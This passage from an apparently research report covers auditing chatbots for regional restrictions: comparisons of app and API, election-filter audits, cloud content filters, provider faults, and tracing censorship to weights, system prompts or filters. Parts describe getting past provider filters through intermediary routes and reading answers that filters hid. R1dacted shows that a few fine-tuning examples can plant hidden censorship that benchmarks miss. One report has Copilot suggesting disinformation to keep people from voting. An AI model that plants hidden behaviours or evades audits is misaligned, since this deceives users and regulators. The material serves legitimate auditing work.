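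The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the app answers, and slightly more consistent across attempts. For ChatGPT, the gap between app and API was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 on the API.

A gap of this size could mislead a regional tester. If the API answered 90 per cent of questions correctly and the app 86.6 per cent, a tester comparing 1,400 independent answers from each would detect the difference about 80 per cent of the time. A tester who had used the API in Boston and the app in Dubai might report that users in Dubai get a weaker model.

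The gap is also difficult to correct for. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to their API requests and varied the sampling and reasoning settings. These changes sometimes altered the results but did not reliably make the API behave like the app. One possible reason is that the models were not identical. Companies do not generally reveal which exact version an app uses, so the researchers had to use the closest match they could find.

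### AI Forensics' election audits

AI Forensics, an organization that audits online platforms, found much stronger evidence of a filter that exists only in an app. In spring 2024, it and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur asked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for advice on campaigning in the European elections. One of the ten requests was for a strategy to dissuade Dutch people from voting, and Copilot suggested spreading false information through anonymous channels. After Nieuwsuur contacted the companies, Google and Microsoft made their chatbots refuse such requests. Gemini's website then refused all ten, in English and Dutch.

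For *Chatbots*, AI Forensics' July 2024 report, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues sent the same ten requests in English to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models through the companies' APIs. None of the 110 answers was a refusal, and two of the Gemini models gave methods for discouraging people from voting.

For any one Gemini model, ten refusals on the website and none through the API give a sign-test p-value of 0.002. This is much stronger evidence than the human judgements in the Dual Standards study provide, although that study used ten times as many statements. The website and API tests were more than two months apart, but Gemini's website was still refusing 98 of 100 election questions in mid-July, so the filter was still in place. An auditor who used only the API would have missed the filter.

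The researchers also measured how consistently Copilot refused. They wrote 50 questions about the European elections and 50 about the American presidential election, translated them into nine other languages and asked each one twice, always from Dutch IP addresses. Copilot refused 50 per cent of the European questions and 54 per cent of the American ones, but the rates varied widely by language. For the European questions, the refusal rate was 90 per cent in English, 80 per cent in Polish, 72 per cent in French and 28 per cent in German.

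Small changes in wording also affected how often Copilot refused. In a separate test with ten questions about each election in five languages, it refused 80 per cent of the European election questions when they used the term "EU" and 62 per cent when they used "Euro". This suggests that the filter reacted to particular words rather than applying a consistent definition of an election question.

Since every request came from the Netherlands, none of these differences was regional. The gap of about 60 points between English and German looks more like a defect than a policy. The research group AlgorithmWatch reports that its work on German state elections substantially improved Copilot's German safeguards. In a later test on German elections, Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* found that Gemini and Copilot declined questions about the electoral process in both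 German and English.

Copilot's filter also changed without explanation. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, repeated the European questions in four languages three months after the first audit. The refusal rate had fallen from 90 to 30 per cent in English and from 80 to 28 per cent in Polish, and was now roughly 30 per cent in all four languages. They entered the questions by hand, whereas the first audit was automated, so the change in method could explain part of the fall.

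Companies do announce some election features for particular countries. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a feature that gives ChatGPT users in the United States information from the organization Democracy Works on voter registration, deadlines and polling places. Any comparison of American and foreign answers about voting from October 2026 onward has to allow for this feature.

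### Default filters at Azure and Amazon Bedrock

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, applies content filters by default to the OpenAI text models it serves. According to Microsoft, the filters check the request and the answer for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and grade the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. The default threshold is medium. Other filters check for attempts to bypass the model's rules and for copyrighted text or code. When a filter blocks something, the customer's software receives an error or a code that identifies the content filter, so a tester who saves the full response can tell a block from a refusal written by the model.

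These filters can affect political questions. Microsoft's examples of medium-severity violence include historical references to genocide and mentions of terrorist groups, even without endorsement. A factual question about a massacre could conceivably trigger the filter on Azure but get an ordinary answer from OpenAI's API. Microsoft also trained and tested the four main filters specifically in eight languages and says that quality may vary in others. Arabic is not one of the eight, so an Arabic test on Azure might produce errors unrelated to the Gulf states.

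By contrast, customers configure the content filters on Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. These filters are off by default, according to a page about a cloud-auditing tool on haitmg.pl. AWS also runs some checks itself. It may block a request if it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For some models, it also stores traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. This check runs offline, so it should not alter the answer, though AWS may later suspend a customer who breaks its rules.

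A model on Bedrock can refuse a request even when all the optional filters are off, because its developer trained it to. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* says that refusals can come from this training, the developer's usage policy or Amazon's own protections, and that the training varies even between versions of the same model.

Bedrock will probably block fewer requests than Azure under default settings, even if the models are identical. Using one cloud in every country removes this difference only if the settings match, because customers can change Azure's filters for each deployment.

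Content filters with the same settings may still behave differently across regions. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *How to explain the difference of behavior of Content filters for Azure*, a customer reported that an identically configured filter worked in Azure's Sweden Central region but never triggered in US East 2 or Western Europe, and that this happened on two separate subscriptions. The working deployment returned the filter's results under a slightly different field name from the others, which suggests that the regions were running different versions of the software. The report is unverified, but an outsider could mistake an accidental difference like this for a policy. A tester can check for it before starting the audit by sending every region a message that should trigger the filter.

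### The missing study of clouds and regions

No published study seems to have tested one closed model with the same sensitive questions across several clouds and regions. The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints covered several cloud companies, but it used open-weight models and neutral prompts and did not compare regions.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. In October 2026, Suzuki tested seven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes. The OpenAI models, for example, ran on OpenAI's API and on Azure. Each model had to decide whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, and to quote the evidence. Suzuki sent 70 such prompts, each five times a day on two days.

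Only Claude Haiku 4.5 differed clearly between the routes. On the first day, its five answers to the same prompt differed for 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's API, but for only two through Bedrock. Its verdict changed on four prompts through Anthropic's API and on none through Bedrock, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.125). For most of the other models, the full text varied on every prompt through both routes, so counting the prompts with varying answers could not have revealed a difference.

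The experiment tested whether a route gives the same answer each time, so it can't show whether one route is stricter than another. Through both of Google's routes, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on a given prompt in all five of a day's runs, but its verdict on one or two prompts changed overnight. That is another reason to test regions at the same time.

Suzuki also ran an open-weights model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single machine and sent it requests from eight sources at once. With a setting that makes each answer independent of the other requests being processed, all the answers to a given prompt were identical. Without that setting, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on five. Server load alone can therefore change some verdicts.

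### Faults that look like policies

Faults can cause much larger differences between routes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some of Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor and offers it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and the faults affected these services very differently.

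The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August, affecting about 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18 per cent, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. A tester who sent 100 separate requests to Anthropic's API during that hour would have expected about 16 to go to the wrong servers, while one using Bedrock would probably have had none.

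The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. This can make a random fault look like a consistent rule. Suppose testers in Dubai and Boston each hold ten conversations of 20 questions during the worst hour, and each conversation has a 16 per cent chance of going entirely to the wrong server. There is about a 17 per cent chance that one city has no affected conversations and the other has at least two. The testers would then have at least 40 affected answers out of 200 in one city and none in the other. If they treated the answers as independent, they would conclude that they had overwhelming evidence of a regional difference. If they counted conversations instead, they would be comparing two out of ten with none, which is not a significant difference.

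The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It affected only Anthropic's own service. A tester looking for model substitution could easily mistake stray Chinese characters for a sign that a Chinese model was answering.

The third fault came from software that prepares Claude to run on Google's processors. The system used a fast approximate method to find the most likely next tokens, and the fault sometimes made it drop the top one. This depended on details such as how many requests the server was handling together, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. This fault did not affect the cloud partners either.

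All three faults reduced quality across many subjects, so harmless control questions would have helped a tester recognize them. That check would not have worked for Copilot's weak German filter, which affected only election questions. A difference limited to one subject is therefore not necessarily deliberate, because a filter built for one subject can fail on that subject alone.

Companies' incident pages can help, but often only after a delay. On 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the Claude problems, marked them as resolved and linked to the full explanation. Anthropic's own tests had not caught the decline users were reporting. A tester who checked the log in mid-August would have found no explanation, so it is worth checking again before publishing.

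A company's explanation does not always satisfy users. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic published another postmortem. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and accused the company of pretending that nothing was wrong. Outsiders usually cannot verify such an explanation, and a company caught applying a hidden rule could also call it a bug. A tester can at least check whether the timing fits. Anthropic finished fixing the earlier routing fault on its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September. If a difference between two routes continued unchanged for weeks after those dates, that fault could no longer explain it.

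## Finding which layer produces a restriction

Comparing answers can show that a chatbot avoids a subject, but rarely whether the weights, the system prompt or a filter is the cause. Two other methods can narrow down the cause. If a developer has published a model's weights, investigators can run the model on their own machines, without the company's filters or system prompt, and see which restrictions remain. They can also read the traffic between the app and the company's servers, which sometimes contains an answer that disappears from the screen before the user can finish reading.

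Which layer produces a restriction matters in a regional audit because a company can switch on a filter for one country alone. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that a restriction in published weights, by contrast, is in every copy of the model, wherever people run it. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese services, because several Chinese developers publish their weights and the government's content rules are public.

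### China's content rules

China's main rules for chatbots, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that may harm national security or that other laws forbid. Earlier rules required companies to label AI-generated content and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba released their first approved public chatbots in August 2023.

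A company can try to comply by training the model to avoid certain subjects or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that training alone is too unreliable for rules as strict as China's, since a trained model still sometimes answers questions it should refuse. Chinese services therefore probably use filters as well, but only testing can show which layer blocks a particular question.

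### Running the weights locally

A local copy of a model is a good baseline only if it is the same version the service runs and the tester uses the same questions and settings for both. If the local copy refuses a question without any system prompt, the weights alone can explain the refusal. If the local copy answers but the company's service refuses, the service may be adding a filter or an instruction, or it may be running a different version.

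Outsiders cannot make this comparison for closed models such as GPT or Claude. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between weights and external filters in such systems opaque.

### The audit of R1's reasoning

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. They then compared R1's reasoning with its final answer on each topic.

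Only 12 topics, or 1.9 per cent, got no answer. Four of these requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned an empty reply. For another 72 topics, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords.

None of this happened with 20 control topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. But if the controls had the same 11 per cent chance of an off-topic answer, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in 20 topics. Qiu and colleagues also made a broader comparison, which gives better evidence. They calculated the share of topic words in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, and this share was significantly lower for sensitive topics than for the controls.

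The four errors point to a filter that rejected the request. The 72 off-topic answers could be due to training, a hidden instruction or a step between the reasoning and the answer, but not to an input filter, because R1 had already reasoned about the topic. A local run might have helped separate these causes, but the study did not include one.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have written without suppression. They gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's text as the expected answer. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "objective" appeared in many of the expected answers but not in R1's actual answers.

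This is weak evidence of suppression because V3 is a different model with its own tendencies. Reasoning logs also tend to include notes on how to answer, such as a reminder to be objective, and V3 might repeat those words even though a finished answer would not normally contain them.

### R1dacted

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censors but other models answer. They gathered candidates from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and then kept only those that R1 censored.

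R1's censorship rate on this set is therefore 100 per cent by design. To get a fairer measure, Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of the categories.

The difference in the type of request is a plausible reason why Qiu and colleagues found a much lower rate of censorship than Naseh and colleagues. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarize or translate sensitive texts, so a request to comment on an issue may also get a different response from a direct question. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that Naseh and colleagues had tested smaller, "distilled" versions of R1 with stricter moderation, but this is wrong, since the distilled versions censored almost nothing.

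The form of the censored answers suggests that the restriction is in R1's weights. R1 skipped its usual reasoning, giving a stock paragraph favourable to China in 97.3 per cent of cases and refusing in the rest. Naseh and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the published model, but they do not say where they ran the full R1, which is too large for most research computers. If they used a hosted copy, its operator could have added instructions.

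They also showed that training alone can produce this behaviour. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary training examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, but scored about as well on mathematics and science tests as a model trained without the 30 answers. A company could therefore build a restriction into a regional model with very little data, and ordinary benchmarks would probably not reveal it. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political subjects, which might make it easier to detect.

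### Why the model version matters

DeepSeek's six distilled models are existing Qwen and Llama models that it trained on about 800,000 examples to imitate R1. Naseh and colleagues ran these models on their own hardware and found that the models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the 10,030 questions. A distilled model has different weights from R1, so it is not a valid baseline for R1. Running one at home therefore cannot show whether R1's restrictions come entirely from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

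Naseh and colleagues also put the questions to DeepSeek-V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The model gave a stock answer to 12.9 per cent of them and refused another 0.5 per cent. The stock answers probably came from the weights, because a filter added by Microsoft would be unlikely to produce a paragraph endorsing Beijing's position on Taiwan. This comparison is also between two different models, V3 and R1, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of a filter.

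The closest match in the study is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The published model clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, while Alibaba's web chat was much stricter under the same model name. This suggests that the website adds a restriction, but Naseh and colleagues give no figures for the web chat and do not establish that it ran the same weights.

Other Alibaba models do carry restrictions in their weights. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the published version of Qwen3-8B censored its answers to 74 per cent of a set of adversarial prompts about China. Several Qwen models returned too many errors through the API to be usable, which is consistent with an additional filter at the API. Across nine open-weights models, slanted answers were far more common than refusals, so a tester who counts only refusals from a local copy could miss most of the restriction.

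### DeepSeek V3 online and local

As part of a study of 12 countries, Lipphardt and colleagues made a more direct comparison by sending sensitive statements to DeepSeek V3 through its API and to a copy on their own servers. According to the main text, the rate of soft moderation, such as evasive or incomplete answers, was 26.8 per cent through the API and 23.2 per cent for the local copy, but the abstract and conclusion say the local copy had the higher rate.

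The main text is more likely to be right, because the appendix that describes the published data also reports the online rate as the higher one, though it gives 26.3 per cent instead of 26.8. Readers can check this by recalculating the rates from the published answers.

The paper lists both copies as V3-0324, but the researchers accessed the online model under the name "deepseek-chat", which has no version number. The two copies are the same version only if DeepSeek did not replace the model behind that name during the roughly three months of data collection.

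Even if the versions were identical, a difference of 3.6 percentage points would be weak evidence of an extra layer. The researchers used each side's default settings, which may have differed. As in the study's comparisons between countries, they did not repeat questions, and some of the statements may have differed.

Outright refusals, errors and empty answers were slightly less common online (3.5 per cent) than locally (4 per cent), so there is no sign that the API was blocking large numbers of requests. But a filter limited to Chinese politics would hardly change the overall rate, because only 107 of the study's 1,118 statements were specifically about China.

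The gap was much larger for statements about religion in China, which were moderated 41.4 per cent of the time online and about 24 per cent locally. The random choice of statements is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the moderation rates for the randomly chosen statements would have had to differ by about 35 points. However, the researchers picked this example from many groups, which makes a large chance difference more likely.

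### One model through two routes

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which tested 20 models on questions about companies' annual reports, contains some of the clearest evidence of a filter outside the weights. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions to its model Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". When the researchers sent the identical requests through NanoGPT, an intermediary that passes requests on to Moonshot's servers, Kimi answered all 20.

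If both routes led to the same model, the difference cannot come from its weights. Eight of the rejected questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and two were about Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions the Hong Kong protests. Another six were about Nintendo. The researchers found nothing politically sensitive in Nintendo's report, so a filter can block a subject that no policy covers.

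Twenty successes out of 20 are unlikely to be due to chance, but Moonshot's filter sometimes treats the same prompt differently. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that the filter blocked a prompt of ordinary encyclopedia text ten times in a row after letting it through twice. The researchers decided to accept a single block as real but to require three successes in a row before treating a prompt as allowed. A regional tester could use a similar rule, because a single request from Boston might succeed by chance.

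Changing the route does not always avoid a filter. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned errors for sensitive prompts even through the gateway OpenRouter. In the financial study, the same model refused nothing through the same gateway, probably because the questions were different. Testers should report the route as well as the model, and not assume that a gateway gives them the model without added filters.

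### Reading the traffic

Ablove and colleagues looked for filters in the web versions of five services in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and asked each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They ran the set five times, which gave 1,200 samples per service.

The researchers' software typed each question into a new chat and recorded what appeared on the screen. It also decrypted the traffic to and from their own browser, which let them compare what the server sent with what the page displayed. All five services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the order of the messages shows how far a request got before something stopped it.

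They found filters at three stages:

- **Input.** The service stops the request before any search or writing begins. Qwen's server, for example, returned an error that named the input stage.
- **Search.** DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes sent search results to the browser but then blocked the answer before it began. Baidu-Chat also stopped some searches before sending any results.
- **Output.** The server sends some or all of an answer, and then the page removes it, cuts it short or replaces it with a warning.

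The table shows how many of the 240 questions (80 in three languages) each service blocked at least once, and the stage where it most often blocked them.

| Service | Company | Questions blocked | Most common stage | Share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | Output | 79% |
| Kimi | Moonshot | 117 | Output | 53% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | Output | 62% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | Input | 74% |
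| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | Input | 89% |

DeepSeek blocked 37 per cent of these questions at least once, whereas Qiu and colleagues failed to get an answer to only 1.9 per cent of theirs. The website may have stricter filters than the API, but this comparison cannot establish that because the two studies used different questions and models.

Input filters blocked the same questions in all five runs, except on Baidu-Chat, where the filter blocked only one request. Output filters blocked 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of them in all five runs. The question an input filter checks is the same in each run, but the model writes a new answer for the output filter to check.

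Inconsistent filtering can be mistaken for a regional difference. Suppose an output filter randomly blocks 40 per cent of answers to a certain question in every country. A tester who asks the question once in Dubai and once in Boston will get different results 48 per cent of the time, even though the policy is the same in both places.

### A full answer behind a refusal

When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content. Software other than the model must have checked the answer and caused the page to remove it. If the weights or the system prompt had made the model refuse, the server would have sent a refusal instead of an answer. Qwen's error codes support this explanation, because they name the output stage.

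It is less clear which layer produces Doubao's output blocks. The chatbot's answers stop abruptly and end with a stock apology in the same stream of text, so the model could have written the apology itself. Ablove and colleagues attribute these cases to a filter because Doubao at the same time displayed a notification suggesting a new subject.

Network traffic can also suggest that a restriction comes from the model's weights. On 36 occasions, DeepSeek replied only with a refusal describing itself as "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". The server sent these refusals as ordinary answers, with no filter code. Naseh and colleagues got the same wording from a distilled model running on their own processors, where DeepSeek's filters could not have added it.

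An unfiltered answer may still be slanted. When the researchers asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, one of its five answers called his removal a normal rotation of officials. The other four gave the official explanation of "lifestyle issues" and mentioned reports of an affair. No filter had acted on the answer about rotation, so reading the traffic would not reveal that anything was wrong with it.

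If the traffic shows that the browser had already received relevant search results when the block occurred, an empty search did not cause the missing answer. Some of the links led to sites that are inaccessible in mainland China, including Wikipedia and *The New York Times*.

In their conference slides, Ablove and colleagues warn that these leaks may not last. A company can hold the text back until its filter has checked it, so finding no hidden answer does not rule out an output filter.

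### The same censorship abroad

Ablove and colleagues ran their main tests from the United States and found Chinese censorship on all five services. They had also tested from public Wi-Fi networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao consistently blocked requests at the input stage in all three places. In every location, Baidu-Chat stopped 14 questions before the search results arrived.

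The server addresses also suggest a shared service. In every location, Kimi and Baidu-Chat each used the same single address, and DeepSeek used the same two. But an address does not always reveal where a model runs. DeepSeek's addresses belonged to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other websites.

These results are evidence that the companies export one policy rather than having a regional variant for American users. Someone who had tested only in Boston might have thought the restrictions were specific to the United States.

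The paper reports no tests from mainland China, where users could face additional restrictions. Chinese companies have treated domestic and foreign users differently before. A 2016 study that Ablove and colleagues cite found that the messaging app WeChat applied one censorship policy in China and another internationally.

The restriction could also depend on the account. Chinese services commonly require a phone number, and some accept only numbers from mainland China. If the researchers used the same accounts in every location, a policy based on the phone number would have produced the same results everywhere.

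Traffic analysis could also help locate a regional rule in a closed model. Suppose the server sends a full answer to users in both Dubai and Boston, but in Dubai a filter code follows and the answer disappears. The tester would know, without seeing the weights, that the output filter caused the difference.

### Which layer each observation points to

The table applies only if the tester has repeated each observation. For the rows that compare two copies of a model, both copies must also be the same version.

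| Observation | Supports | Rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A local copy with no system prompt refuses | Weights | The need for a filter to explain the refusal, but not the presence of one |
| A local copy answers, but the company's service refuses | System prompt, search or a filter | Weights alone |
| The company's own API blocks a request that succeeds through an intermediary | A filter on the company's own API | Weights |
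| The server returns an error before any search or text | Input filter | Output filter, and a refusal written by the model |
| Relevant search results arrive, then a filter code but no text | A filter after the search | Input filter, and a search that found nothing |
| The traffic contains a nearly complete answer, but the screen shows a refusal | Output filter | Input filter, and a refusal caused by the weights or system prompt |
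| The traffic contains only a refusal, with no filter code | Weights or system prompt, or a filter that leaves no trace | A filter that removes an answer after sending it |
| The reasoning is on topic, but the answer is not | Weights, system prompt or a step between the reasoning and the answer | Input filter |
| The answer is slanted, and a local copy gives the same slant | Weights | The need for a system prompt or filter to explain the slant |

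## Evidence that providers and regulators can supply

A chatbot's traffic can show that a filter removed an answer in Dubai, but not who asked for the filter or why. The company's own records could show both.

Outside testing is also a poor way to prove that no regional rule exists. Suppose a company has a special rule about one politician out of 2,000. A tester who asks about 100 of them at random has a 5 per cent chance of including that politician. If the company recognizes the tester's accounts and serves them the global version, even asking about all 2,000 will not reveal the rule. Companies could supply some of the missing evidence with little effort, while other kinds would require them to change how they run their servers.

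### Published system prompts and change logs

At a minimum, companies can publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI did so. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading systems. Publishing a model's weights does not replace publishing its system prompt. Anyone could run DeepSeek's and Meta's models with their own prompt, but the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025 that neither company disclosed the prompt used in its hosted service.

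Anthropic has published prompts for Claude's website and phone apps since August 2024, with dated entries when they change. According to its *System prompts* page as of November 2026, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, use unpublished versions, and the published updates do not apply to the API. The page does not mention countries, so a reader can't tell whether any of the unpublished versions is regional. A tester in Dubai who recovers a sentence missing from Anthropic's page should therefore check whether it also appears in Boston, with the same search setting, before treating the omission as suspicious.

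xAI publishes more. Its public repository has included the prompts for Grok on its own website and on X, and the text that xAI inserts ahead of developers' instructions in API requests. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, the files are templates, which are more useful to an auditor than finished prompts. A finished prompt shows what one user got. A template also shows the conditions under which the software adds a sentence, so a reader in Boston could find a paragraph meant only for users in Dubai, provided the condition is in the published file.

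Outsiders still have to trust that the published file is the one in use. In July 2025 xAI blamed a series of antisemitic answers partly on a line in Grok's system prompt, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the history of published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison suggested making it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Until a company does that, a rule's absence from its published prompts is only modest evidence that the rule does not exist.

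Neither Anthropic's page nor the institute's list of xAI's prompts includes a prompt labelled for a particular country. A change log would be much more useful for regional audits if each entry named the countries and products it applied to, even if nearly every entry applied to all of them.

### One log probability per token

A company that wants to keep its prompts private could instead return a log probability for each token of its answers. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (ICML 2026), Kim and Lee studied how much an auditor could learn from ordinary API traffic without choosing the prompts. They tested 182 model variants from six families. With one log probability per token, they could usually tell whether a model was descended from a known one.

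The method scored the descendant higher than the non-descendant in 85 to 100 per cent of pairs, even though both models in each pair came from the same family and were therefore hard to tell apart.

The method could not identify which descendant an API was serving or how the descendants were related, and it failed against system prompts designed to mislead it. Kim and Lee therefore recommend using it to decide which services deserve a closer look, not as proof for enforcement. A regional auditor could not use it, or the fingerprinting methods that match a fine-tuned model to its parent, to determine whether anyone had altered the global model.

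*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the harder problem of reconstructing the models' family tree, but it assumes much better access. The auditor must be able to submit any prompt with any answer and see the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. The auditor also needs test questions for each task on which someone may have fine-tuned the models. The method doesn't yet cover a secret regional policy, because the paper leaves unknown tasks to future work.

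Log probabilities are probably more useful for comparing one region with another, or with its own past, as in the tracking method described earlier. According to Cai and colleagues, seven of 11 API providers returned them in some form in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave up to 20 per position, and Together AI and Cohere gave one, which would be enough to meet Kim and Lee's standard. Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon Bedrock gave none.

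If a company returned the raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, an auditor could recover part of the model's structure. To choose the next token after a text x, a model calculates a list of d numbers, h(x), and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, W:

scores = W × h(x)

The vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so all possible lists of scores lie in a d-dimensional space that depends on W. Cai and colleagues suggest that monitoring this space could reveal fine-tuning, substitution or a hidden system prompt. This should detect most substitutions, but the claim about system prompts looks wrong, because a system prompt changes h(x) and not W. The space should therefore stay the same, as it should after fine-tuning that does not change the last layer. In any case, they found no well-known provider that returned all the scores.

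### Hardware that attests which code and weights ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the company operating the machine cannot secretly read or alter. Ordinary processors have had such areas for years, and Nvidia has added them to its recent AI chips. The hardware can produce a signed report of what is running inside, which is called attestation. Cai and colleagues built an endpoint that works roughly as follows:

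1. The main processor starts a virtual machine with protected memory and sets up a secure channel to the AI chip.
2. As the machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the operating system's core files. A hash is a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character of the file.
3. One of those files contains a program that checks the disk, which holds the rest of the system and the software that runs the model.
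4. That software calculates a hash of the weights and checks that it matches the one registered under the model's name.
5. The software creates an encryption key inside the protected area, and the hardware signs a report that ties this key to the hashes.
6. The user checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of the published source code, and encrypts every request with the key. The provider cannot then intercept the request and pass it to another model.

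The software has to be open source so that the user can know what a given hash stands for, but the weights can stay secret. Anyone can calculate the correct hash for an open-weights model, while users of a closed model can only check that the hash is the same each time. Matching hashes would still show that users in Dubai and Boston are served the same weights, which no outside test of a closed model can establish.

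Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running the smallest Llama 3 on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection.

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | With protection | Without | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 3% fewer |

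The last row matters most to a provider, because busy services handle many requests at once and charge by the token. A loss of 3 per cent is small, but this was an 8-billion-parameter model on a single chip. The largest models run across many chips that constantly exchange data, and the experiment did not measure the overhead of protecting that traffic. Users would have to trust the chip makers instead of the AI company. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights, would avoid this, but Cai and colleagues note that it adds substantial overhead for large models.

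### Why the prompt and the filters need attestation too

Attesting only to the weights would prove very little about a regional policy. A system prompt is part of the model's input, so the hash of the weights is the same whether or not the prompt tells the model to avoid discussing an opposition leader. An output filter acts after the model has generated its answer, so a company could truthfully attest that it runs identical weights in Dubai and Boston while deleting half the answers in Dubai.

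To rule this out, the company would have to put the prompt template, the filters and their rule lists inside the protected area, where the hash covers them. The user's encrypted connection would also have to end there. Otherwise the company's app could add instructions before encrypting the message, or hide an answer after decrypting it. Web search is harder to include because the results come from outside and change constantly.

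Matching hashes would not guarantee matching behaviour. A single worldwide template can contain the instruction "if the user is in the UAE, do not discuss the succession", and its hash would be the same in every country. A company could also train one set of weights to answer differently whenever the prompt mentions Dubai. Auditors would have to read the template to find the first rule, and test the model with prompts that mention different locations to find the second. Attestation would at least ensure that those tests apply to the system customers use, because the company could no longer show auditors a different one.

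### What European law requires

Attestation is voluntary, and a company is unlikely to attest to a policy it wants to hide. Regulators, however, can demand information. The European Union has the most developed powers of this kind, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms and search engines.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first chatbot designated under the Act, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature had already reached 120.4 million by October 2025, according to *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates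 ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*), so it is too early to judge its compliance.

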